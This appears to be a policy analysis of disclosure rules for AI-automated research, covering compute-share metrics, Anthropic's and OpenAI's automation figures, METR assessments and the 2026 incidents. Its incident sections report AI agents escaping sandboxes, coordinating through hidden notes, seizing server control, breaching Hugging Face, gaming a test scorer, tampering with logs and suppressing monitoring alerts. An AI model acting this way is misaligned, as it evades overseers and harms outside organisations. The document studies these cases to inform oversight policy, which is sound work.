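One possible rule would require a filing whenever the share rises by ten percentage points. The jump from 18% to 35% would easily qualify. If the rule instead required a filing whenever the share doubles, the company would narrowly avoid one. The doubling rule would also require a filing for a rise from 1% to 2% but not for a rise from 80% to 95%, even though the latter cuts the share of work that people still direct from 20% to 5%. That change could matter a great deal for both oversight and the speed of research.

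Any rule based on the share alone can also cause false alarms. Suppose a large training run directed by people ends and total use falls from a rate of 1,000,000 hours a quarter to about 514,000. The agents still use 180,000 hours a quarter, but their share rises from 18% to 35%. The regulator could avoid many of these false alarms by asking for the number of autonomous hours as well as the share, and by measuring both over several weeks.

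It would make more sense to ask how the change affected oversight. If agents nearly double their hours and their output rises in proportion, the company will produce about 97,000 outputs a quarter. If its reviewers still read 4,000, they will cover about 4% of the total, and their chance of missing all ten flaws will rise from 43% to about 66%. A company that had hired enough reviewers to keep pace would have a better case for waiting until its regular filing.

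Even a material change might not oblige the company to do anything except report it. Under the blueprint, frameworks base their thresholds on a model's behavior or its performance in evaluations, not on the share of computing power. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, ARI does not propose a level of automation that would trigger limits. The filings could lead the regulator to demand more frequent reports or raise its standards in the next cycle. Officials would still have to decide how much automation is too much, but they would have several quarters of data to use.

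### Gaming and leaks

A company could lower its reported figure by reclassifying the work without changing it. For example, if an engineer approves the agents' plans every morning, the company could count 90,000 of the 180,000 hours as human-directed, which would reduce the reported share from 18% to 9%. Chan and colleagues, who also propose tracking how companies distribute their computing power, say that systems to classify its use still need to be developed.

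ARI proposes using the same measures for every developer, requiring companies to keep internal records, and letting the regulator examine those records or hire an accredited outside verifier to do so. This should deter outright lying. It would do less to stop companies from interpreting a vague rule in their own favor, which is hard to prosecute as a knowing falsehood. Companies can also get around a precise rule. For example, if a job counts as autonomous once it has run for an hour without human input, a company can avoid that classification by having someone click "continue" every 59 minutes.

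An examiner who talks to the staff would soon find this out, which is a good reason to combine the filings with inspections. The regulator could also require a company that changes its method to recalculate its earlier figures, so that a new definition is not mistaken for a fall in automation.

Companies may worry more about who else sees the filings. The figures would show where a company puts its computing power and how well its agents work, which rivals and foreign intelligence services would want to know. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes security controls that match the filings' sensitivity, and exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. The exemptions would stop competitors from obtaining filings through records requests, though trade-secret law might do so anyway. They would not protect the filings from hackers.

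The annual combined report could leak information too, because it would cover so few companies. If only two developers reported in some category, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. With five developers this would be harder, but a company with good guesses about three of its rivals could estimate the fourth. Statistical agencies withhold or round figures to prevent this, and the regulator could do the same.

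Secrecy also works against ARI's own aims. In its September letter, ARI complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do. Under the blueprint, outside researchers would still not see any one company's figures on how much of its research is automated, except perhaps in safety work. The public dispute over whether automated research is accelerating would therefore continue without most of the evidence ARI wants to collect. Publishing the figures after a delay might help, since two-year-old figures would be much less useful to a company's rivals, but the blueprint does not provide for this.

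### Staff to read the filings

Five developers would send 20 regular filings a year, plus any reports of material changes, so reading them would not take many people. Checking them is harder, because an examiner has to understand a company's scheduling logs and research practices well enough to know what is missing.

ARI wants dedicated funding, special hiring powers (perhaps using the pay rules of a national laboratory) and a standing team to examine developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. It concedes that the government probably could not continuously examine every developer in every area of risk. Private verifiers would therefore do some of the compliance checks, but only after the government had certified that enough good ones existed. Developers' fees would pass through a fund controlled by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a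 set share of its revenue from one developer. These rules would partly solve the problem of companies paying their own assessors. The government would always judge for itself whether frameworks were adequate and would keep doing some of the other examinations.

It is unclear how soon any of this could work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that OpenAI's similar plan compressed "a multi-year build" into single sentences, and some of that criticism also applies to ARI. The regulator would have to recruit specialists developers also want to hire, and write measurement rules that nobody has tested. But ARI avoids the legal gap that OpenAI's plan could open, because under ARI, complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well.

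A capable regulator might also abuse its powers. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) favours giving the government more visibility into automated research, but warns against creating a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. ARI would limit the regulator's powers by statute and have the scheme expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An emergency order to halt a developer's work would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Fist and colleagues also want policies to impose little burden, or be useful anyway, if automated research turns out not to be dangerous. The quarterly filings alone might meet that test, but it is less clear that the full system of standards, examiners and verifiers would.

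### What the compute share misses

The most serious weakness of the main measure is that an agent can have great influence while using very little computing power. In the invented filing, suppose 500,000 of the 820,000 human-directed hours went on one large training run. The run counts as human-directed because a senior researcher approved it, but agents wrote all of its code in 200 hours. The company would correctly report an autonomous share of 18%, although agents carried out or wrote the code for 68% of the work by computing time. A serious mistake in that code would affect the new model.

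The share can also fall as agents improve. If next quarter's agents need half as much computing power to do the same work, autonomous use drops from 180,000 hours to 90,000. With everything else unchanged, the share falls to about 10%, and officials might conclude that the company has become more cautious.

ARI recognises a similar problem with its coverage threshold but does not discuss it for the compute share. The rest of the filing would help somewhat, since the oversight conditions depend on whether people have material control, regardless of how many chips the agents use. A company's own estimates might also show agents doing more research while their compute share fell. But officials would then be relying on the supplement to correct the main figure, which is awkward for a scheme that ranks auditable measures first.

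A better remedy might be for filings to list the actions that AI systems have permission to take on their own. Chan and colleagues treat these permissions as a sign of how far automation has gone. An examiner can check them against a company's access controls about as easily as computing hours against its logs. In the invented filing, the list would show whether agents could change the training code or the monitoring software without approval, even if each change took only a few minutes.

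## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own research automation

No law yet requires companies to publish figures on research automation, but Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in September 2026. Their figures indicate what a large developer can already measure, and so what lawmakers could reasonably ask for. The two companies measured different things, and neither set of figures directly shows how much faster research is going.

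### Anthropic's index

Anthropic announced a prototype R&D Automation Index on 17 September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages and documents, and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale of automation. In August, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, including roughly two-thirds in which agents did large parts under close human direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

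The ratings involve a lot of judgement. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run is slow. If Claude finds the fault, fixes it and tests the fix while the engineer watches, Claude led the task. If the engineer told Claude where to look and pieced the answer together, Claude collaborated. In either case, the Slack record might show only that the problem was solved. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method. If Anthropic later uses a newer model as the rater, part of any change in the index could come from the new rater.

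The index can also jump when the underlying change is gradual, because it counts only work where Claude's share is above a threshold. If Claude did 70% of a typical debugging job in February and 85% in August, and the raters set the threshold at 80%, all of that work would move into the "leads" category at once. The rise from under 1% to 26% is still striking, but it doesn't mean Claude's contribution grew 26-fold.

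Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises its AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. Another system reviewed transcripts afterwards. It flagged one or two in every thousand, about 100,000 a week, for further automated review, and passed about 50 a week to people. These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people saw about one in every one to two million this way. That is at most about 0.0001%, far below the 0.01% that Pistillo and colleagues gave as an upper limit for dedicated safety review.

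During one week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, and the share was about 12% for research driven by AI. BusinessToday reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company also cautioned that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing much computing power. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes this use of computing power as "safety monitoring", which would be a much narrower activity than safety work.

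### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI had published its own figures on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that completes clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

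The most quoted figure is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. At the August ratio, if 1,000 researchers each worked eight hours, their agents would run for a combined 24,800 hours that day. The ratio measures running time, so an agent that spent all night on a dead end would add as much to it as one that spent the night finding a serious bug. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

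OpenAI's other measures have similar limits. When researchers are ranked by their use of agents, the median researcher consumed more than $600 of AI output a day and the one at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, but OpenAI values this output at the prices it charges customers. It also counts managers and infrastructure staff in the research organisation as researchers. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power by then.

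Task success comes closer to measuring useful research. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This fits the definition of an intern, who works under direction, but suggests the system is less independent than its name might imply. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents failed more often on those tasks, the published success rates are too high.

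OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence that people make the important decisions, because OpenAI measured how much text the agents produced. A recommendation to launch one experiment and cancel another might take a paragraph, while the code for the experiment takes thousands of lines.

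The most useful lesson for a lawmaker may be that reports need to cover the whole company. OpenAI's new security rules for Astra took effect on 7 August. In the week after, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, but researchers moved other models onto the free chips, which offset about 85% of the decline. An official who received figures only for the restricted models would have concluded that research had slowed sharply.

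OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and says it will continue to publish in the meantime. Anthropic also plans regular updates. Both companies publish detailed figures voluntarily, but Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish anything comparable. The nearest figure from Google, which Chan and colleagues cite from its parent company, Alphabet, is that AI generates 50% of Google's new code. That figure covers only coding, and it covers a very large business, most of which has nothing to do with building AI models.

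### From a share of work to a speed-up

Anthropic's 26% is the share of work that Claude leads, not a measure of how much faster research goes. The speedup can be estimated with Amdahl's law, the formula behind the sceptics' argument about bottlenecks. If Claude did its 26% ten times as fast as people would, research as a whole would go 1 / (0.74 + 0.26/10), or about 1.3, times as fast. Even if Claude finished its share instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude led 80% of the work at the same tenfold speed, research would go about 3.6 times as fast.

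Claude writes roughly 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but researchers do much more than write code. If coding once took half their time, 80% of the coding is 40% of the research, and the gain is about 1.6. A gain of 3.6 would require coding to have taken all of their time.

The work that Claude does under close direction could matter more than the work it leads. If people and Claude together did 64% of the work twice as fast as people alone, Claude led 26% at ten times human speed, and the last 10% went no faster than before, research as a whole would go about 2.2 times as fast. The headline figure leaves out the work done together, which is the largest category, and nobody has published a reliable speed for that work or for the work Claude leads.

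All these calculations treat the AI share as a share of the time the work took before AI helped, but Anthropic's index describes the work done now. If 26% of today's working time went on tasks that AI had made ten times faster, the same work would have taken 0.74 + 0.26 × 10, or about 3.3 times as long, without AI. The same percentage can mean a speed-up of 1.3 or 3.3 times, depending on whether it is a share of working time before or after AI helped. Neither calculation fits Anthropic's index exactly, because the index counts work rather than hours. A law that required companies to report an AI share would have to specify what it was a share of.

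The formula also assumes that tasks happen one after another, that supervision takes no time and that the total amount of work stays the same. Anthropic's experience contradicts the last two assumptions. The Next Web reports that human code review has become a constraint there as Claude writes more code. In a 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, 27% of the work that Claude helped with was tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. Such work raises the AI share without necessarily bringing the next model closer. Some of it may be valuable, such as an extra experiment that reveals a mistake, but the formula doesn't account for that value.

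### Asking the staff

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the 12-fold figure applied to a researcher's whole job, at least 92% of that job would have to take almost no time.

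Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR has particular reason to be wary because, in its 2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. One contributor to a discussion started by wunan on the forum LessWrong cites that trial as a reason to disbelieve a reported median twofold gain among heavy users.

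The slowdown found in the trial is now out of date. The trial used early 2025 tools, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) refers to newer data on how AI "accelerates software developers". The trial still shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Staff surveys may still show which tasks AI helps with most, but a law that relied on them to measure acceleration would mostly collect opinions.

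### Measuring the models

METR instead measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

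The assessment rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR found that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate.

That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how METR analysed the data. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The tests also overrepresent tasks that are easy to grade, so progress on vaguer problems may be slower. METR's overall estimate was about twice the old rate, though it said it would not be surprised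 by 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the rate of progress from 1 to about 1.8, which is more than Claude could have achieved through the 26% of work that it leads, at least under Amdahl's law. The reason may be that staff mostly used AI as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions, as they told METR in interviews. The comparison is rough because better test scores are not the same as faster research, but it gives another reason not to treat the "leads" share as the main measure of acceleration.

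Anthropic's estimates are a little lower than METR's. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. Infobae reports that the estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was 1.7 times. It also reports that METR attributed its higher figure to the new models it had included before their release. Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October, the Indian Express reports. Thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had hardly accelerated, apart from one jump with Mythos.

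This is direct evidence for disclosure that covers internal models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also argues that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies. Some well-informed outsiders underestimated the change. Thezvi reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

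Anthropic publishes a great deal, but its public risk report in August left out its central estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. The report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

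The public statement fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it didn't show how close that guess was to the warning threshold the company had set itself for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A rule requiring companies to publish a range with each estimate would have made this uncertainty visible without revealing any research secrets.

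The August figure also uses a slightly different baseline from METR's. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with the company's progress in 2024 and 2025, when staff already had some help from AI. Both are reasonable measures of acceleration, but officials who received one kind of figure from one company and the other kind from its rival could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

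### Measures of oversight

Many of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose concern how well people oversee AI research rather than how fast it goes. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and what it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check or by leaving staff with less understanding of the code. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and monitoring agents around the clock is more acceptable than monitoring people.

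Anthropic's monitor blocks one decision in 47,000, which could mean either that the agents seldom misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot of misbehaviour. To measure how much a monitor catches, Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments or plant backdoors in a sealed copy of the research environment, and counting how often the company's real oversight system catches it. If the monitor caught 80% of these attempts and was equally good at catching real misbehaviour, and if all of the roughly 21,000 blocks in August were justified, it would have missed about 5,300 harmful decisions. Some blocks are surely false alarms, and an agent pursuing its own hidden goal might behave differently from one following a tester's instructions. But even a rough detection rate would be more useful than the number of blocks alone.

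Another metric covers AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as which research to prioritise or whether to start a training run. The company would survey the people involved each time it made such a decision. The survey would record influence that OpenAI's count of text misses, such as a short recommendation that changed a billion-dollar training plan.

Chan and colleagues think more than one metric is needed. If AI took part in more major decisions and the defect rate in its work also rose, that would be much more worrying than either change alone. They recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, with the results perhaps published as industry-wide totals. They identify four promising candidates for reporting: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes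 to computing.

The last of these measures, computing power's share of research spending, is the simplest. If a company spends $9 billion on computing power for research and $1 billion on its researchers, the share is 90%. The share could rise because machines are replacing people, but it could equally rise because chips have become more expensive or the company has started one very large training run. Officials would also need the headcount, and even then they would only be inferring whether machines had replaced people. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish more direct measures, so this one is more useful for companies that publish nothing.

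### What an outsider could check

An auditor with access to a company's records could verify some of these figures almost completely and others hardly at all.

| Figure | Evidence an auditor could use | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on computing | Accounts and payroll | Whether AI caused a change |
| Agent-workdays | Agents' run logs | Whether the work was useful |
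| Computing power for safety | Scheduling logs and project records | Which projects count as safety |
| Blocked decisions | The monitor's logs | How much the monitor missed |
| Share of work that AI leads | A sample of the records, rated again by people | Where "collaborates" ends and "leads" begins |
| Success on research tasks | A sample of tasks with known outcomes | How the excluded tasks turned out |
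| Growth in test scores | New tests on released and unreleased models | Progress on work that is hard to grade |
| Staff estimates of productivity | The survey and the answers | Whether the answers are right |

The figures near the top are the easiest to verify and the least informative about acceleration. An auditor could also use scheduling logs to check the compute share that ARI wants. Growth in test scores is the exception, because it bears directly on speed and an auditor can check it fairly well, but only if the company lets them test unreleased models. Someone without that access could repeat the calculation only for public models and would get a lower result.

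People outside Anthropic could check its index by rating a few hundred pieces of work without seeing Claude's ratings. If the two sets of ratings differed by only a few points, the concern about AI judging its own work would largely disappear. If they differed a lot, the raters could read the disputed cases to find out whether Claude's ratings were too high or the definitions were vague. They should also rate some of February's records, because a constant bias would matter less than one that had changed. The check needs no new technology, but outsiders would need the company's permission to read Slack messages that may contain research secrets and personal remarks.

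Public records allow some independent research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* compares changes in human review with signs of AI use in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. These projects publicly record who approved each piece of code, so other researchers can repeat the analysis. Outsiders cannot apply the method to the private code at Anthropic or OpenAI, where the most capable agents work. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could also estimate headcounts and the distribution of computing power from public sources, though a company could dispute these estimates without disclosing its own numbers.

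In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions in METR's assessment made it harder for others to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger. This is a strong argument for withholding the techniques behind the speed-up, but a much weaker one for withholding the estimate itself, its range and the method, which METR published without revealing the techniques. A law could similarly require a public report containing the estimate, range and method, and a confidential filing, checked by an auditor, containing the supporting evidence.

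## The 2026 incidents and what reporting rules would have caught

In the most serious of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. SB 53 was already in force, but it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so it probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach on that ground. The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report it. On a fairly natural reading, the Act would also have required OpenAI to report in May, six weeks before the breach, that agents were getting out of their training environment.

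| Event | When it happened | When people outside the company learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July (public) |
| Breaches by Google's models | May | September (Google confirmed them) |
| OpenAI agents in training reach the internet without permission | By 26 May | August (public) |
| OpenAI models access non-public data on Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | June | September (Australian government) |
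| OpenAI agents take control of an internal OpenAI server | 26 June to 5 July | 6 July (the software's maker, about the flaw); August (public) |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July (Hugging Face announces an intrusion); 20 July (OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved); 21 July (OpenAI tells the public) |

The public heard about the Hugging Face intrusion within three days of its end because the victim had detected it. In the Anthropic, Google and Australian cases, disclosure took about three or four months. The developers did not necessarily hide the incidents for that long, since a company may discover a breach well after it happens.

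### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the agents' behaviour to training runs in May. OpenAI had blocked one agent's internet access but, on 8 May, unintentionally gave it a spreadsheet task that required online files. The agent tried to get around the block and failed. By 13 May, other agents were leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied their software, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

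On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Responders found that agents were exchanging messages through a server and using it to move around the network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity caused the server to fail, and on 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, closed some of the security gaps and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

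Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Some ran on a research model whose training had overlapped with the earlier notes and internet access, and these agents set up a new message board. Over the next few days, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

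Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts in its report that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the breach. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

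The technical report gives some support to both versions. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an internal alert showed that agents were misbehaving on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials while investigating. When it reported these the next day, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. For a reporting deadline, the choice between 19 and 20 July matters far less than whether the deadline should have run from one of the warnings in May, June or early July.

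### Testing, training and research work

The July breach happened during a test in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company never intended to release it, so a law that applied only to released models would not have covered it.

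An agent doing research for OpenAI's staff may be less likely to break into another company than an agent taking a hacking test. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. But the experiment provides little evidence about agents inside the company that run without those instructions and software.

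The May incidents are harder to attribute to a hacking test, because the agents were training on ordinary tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet or finding a file of protein data. Another incident occurred on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. According to the California complaint, as IBTimes UK reports it, an agent in a training run escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

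Escapes during training matter especially for research automation because training shapes what a model does afterwards. OpenAI's report does not prove that the July agents built a message board because of what happened in May, but the sequence resembles the one that worries Pistillo and colleagues, in which a fault in one round of development carries over into the next. Agents also left material on OpenAI's systems that a different internal model found on 19 July and used to regain administrator access.

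The incident closest to research work became public in early October. OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Nobody has linked this to a breach of another organisation. It may still be the most relevant incident for a law on automated research, because people already read little of what research agents do and depend on monitors for the rest.

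### What SB 53 would have required

In July, agents escaped, coordinated an attack and took another company's code. SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury, and no public account mentions either, so the incident would not qualify as a reportable loss of control.

The narrow wording was deliberate. An analysis for the California Legislature lists, among the bill's amendments, "reducing the scope of certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm. Summaries of the law can omit this condition. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, for example, lists loss of control as a reportable incident without saying that someone must be hurt.

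A breach also qualifies if it causes harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, but nothing Hugging Face or OpenAI has reported comes near 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage.

That leaves deception of the developer, which requires no injury. OpenAI's agents may well have done this. METR investigated them with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents spent days working on ways to trick the test's scorer into accepting false solutions, and tried to tamper with logs.

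SB 53 makes an exception for an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. This exception probably does not apply to ExploitGym. OpenAI could point out that the test is meant to elicit hacking, but it asks models to attack assigned targets, not to fool the company running it.

The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which gives OpenAI a better defence. The company could argue that agents fixated on cheating in one test are weak evidence about the chance of a disaster that kills 50 people. But OpenAI itself called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape" in its report, and models that can hack a well-defended company while deceiving their developer seem more dangerous than models that cannot. A company lawyer could defend either reading, which is a flaw in a law meant to make clear when companies must report. OpenAI may have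 reported the incident anyway, but the public would not necessarily know, because SB 53 keeps such reports confidential.

The October case fits the deception rule better, because it arose from real internal use. An agent that suppressed an alert to hide something from its supervisors would be deceiving them, but an agent that openly turned off a monitor, perhaps because it was slowing down the agent's work, might not be.

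The Australian case would probably fall outside SB 53. According to the complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI models accessed non-public data on government websites. Accessing data without permission is neither an injury nor, by itself, a deception of OpenAI. The breaches at Anthropic and Google would probably also fall outside the law unless they involved an injury or a model that deceived its developer.

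California has sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, but no court has ruled on the claims. The choice of laws suggests that the state's most useful laws against the July breach were general ones written long before frontier AI. It does not show that OpenAI complied with SB 53, because California's unfair competition law covers many kinds of unlawful business practices.

### What the FRONTIER Act would have required

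The FRONTIER Act counts a loss of control as an incident even when nobody is harmed, so the July breach would almost certainly have qualified. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet, but they got online and attacked another company for days before anyone at OpenAI connected them with the attack.

It is less certain that the bill would have required OpenAI to report the May escapes, because it does not define loss of control. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control of agents that its staff could switch off. The 27 June alert shows how that argument could apply, since responders knew what the agents were doing and decided to let the test continue. However, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading control of such developer" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). An agent that gets around a restriction on internet access has evaded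 its developer's control in the ordinary sense, even if staff could still switch it off. Regulators would do well to adopt that reading explicitly, because a company that watches an escape and does nothing should not have a lighter duty to report than one that fails to notice.

On that reading, the Australian access, the September escape and the breaches at Anthropic and Google would also count, if the models went beyond what their developers had allowed.

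The deadline depends on when the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. OpenAI's staff had such facts on at least four dates. The table shows when a report would have been due under the bill's 72-hour deadline, and under a 15-day deadline like California's if it applied to the same events.

| What OpenAI staff knew | Date | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
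|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training had reached the internet without permission | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Agents in a cyber test were exchanging messages and moving around the network | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents had administrator-level control of an internal server | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Agents had probably breached Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

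Officials would have received a report on the May escapes at least a month before the breach under either a 72-hour or a 15-day deadline. With the 72-hour deadline, they would also have heard about the June and early July warnings before the breach began. With the 15-day deadline, they would have heard about the June alert in the middle of the breach and about the compromised server a week after the breach ended.

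The 72-hour deadline would have mattered least for the breach, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. It had also told JFrog, which makes the server software, about a vulnerability one day after finding the compromise on 5 July. So 72 hours seems long enough for a short first notice. The news was delayed because people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem but did not treat them as an incident that outsiders needed to know about.

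Earlier reports might not have prevented the breach. Officials would have needed to understand why notes between agents mattered, and OpenAI's own leaders did not. The FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and a few agents going online in May would hardly have met that standard. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* sums up the bill's approach as "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events". The most likely benefit is that the agency would have asked OpenAI whether the agents could still communicate, and asked again before the tests resumed on 7 July.

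### Whose knowledge starts the clock

Starting the reporting deadline when a company knows of an incident seems fair, since it cannot report what it has not discovered. But on 27 June, on-call responders at OpenAI knew things that senior leaders did not. OpenAI's deadline might have run from 20 July if a law counted only what executives understood, but it would have run from June at the latest if the law counted the facts available to the people who handled the alerts. The FRONTIER Act's reference to supporting facts favours the earlier date, but lawmakers could avoid the dispute by specifying that a company knows whatever any employee responsible for monitoring or incident response knows.

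A model that deceives its developer delays the discovery of incidents, so the most successful deceptions would be reported last. A company with weak monitoring would also discover and report fewer incidents than a careful rival. A law could partly correct for this by requiring developers to search old logs for similar behaviour after each serious incident. OpenAI did something similar after July by reviewing millions of records of past training and test runs.

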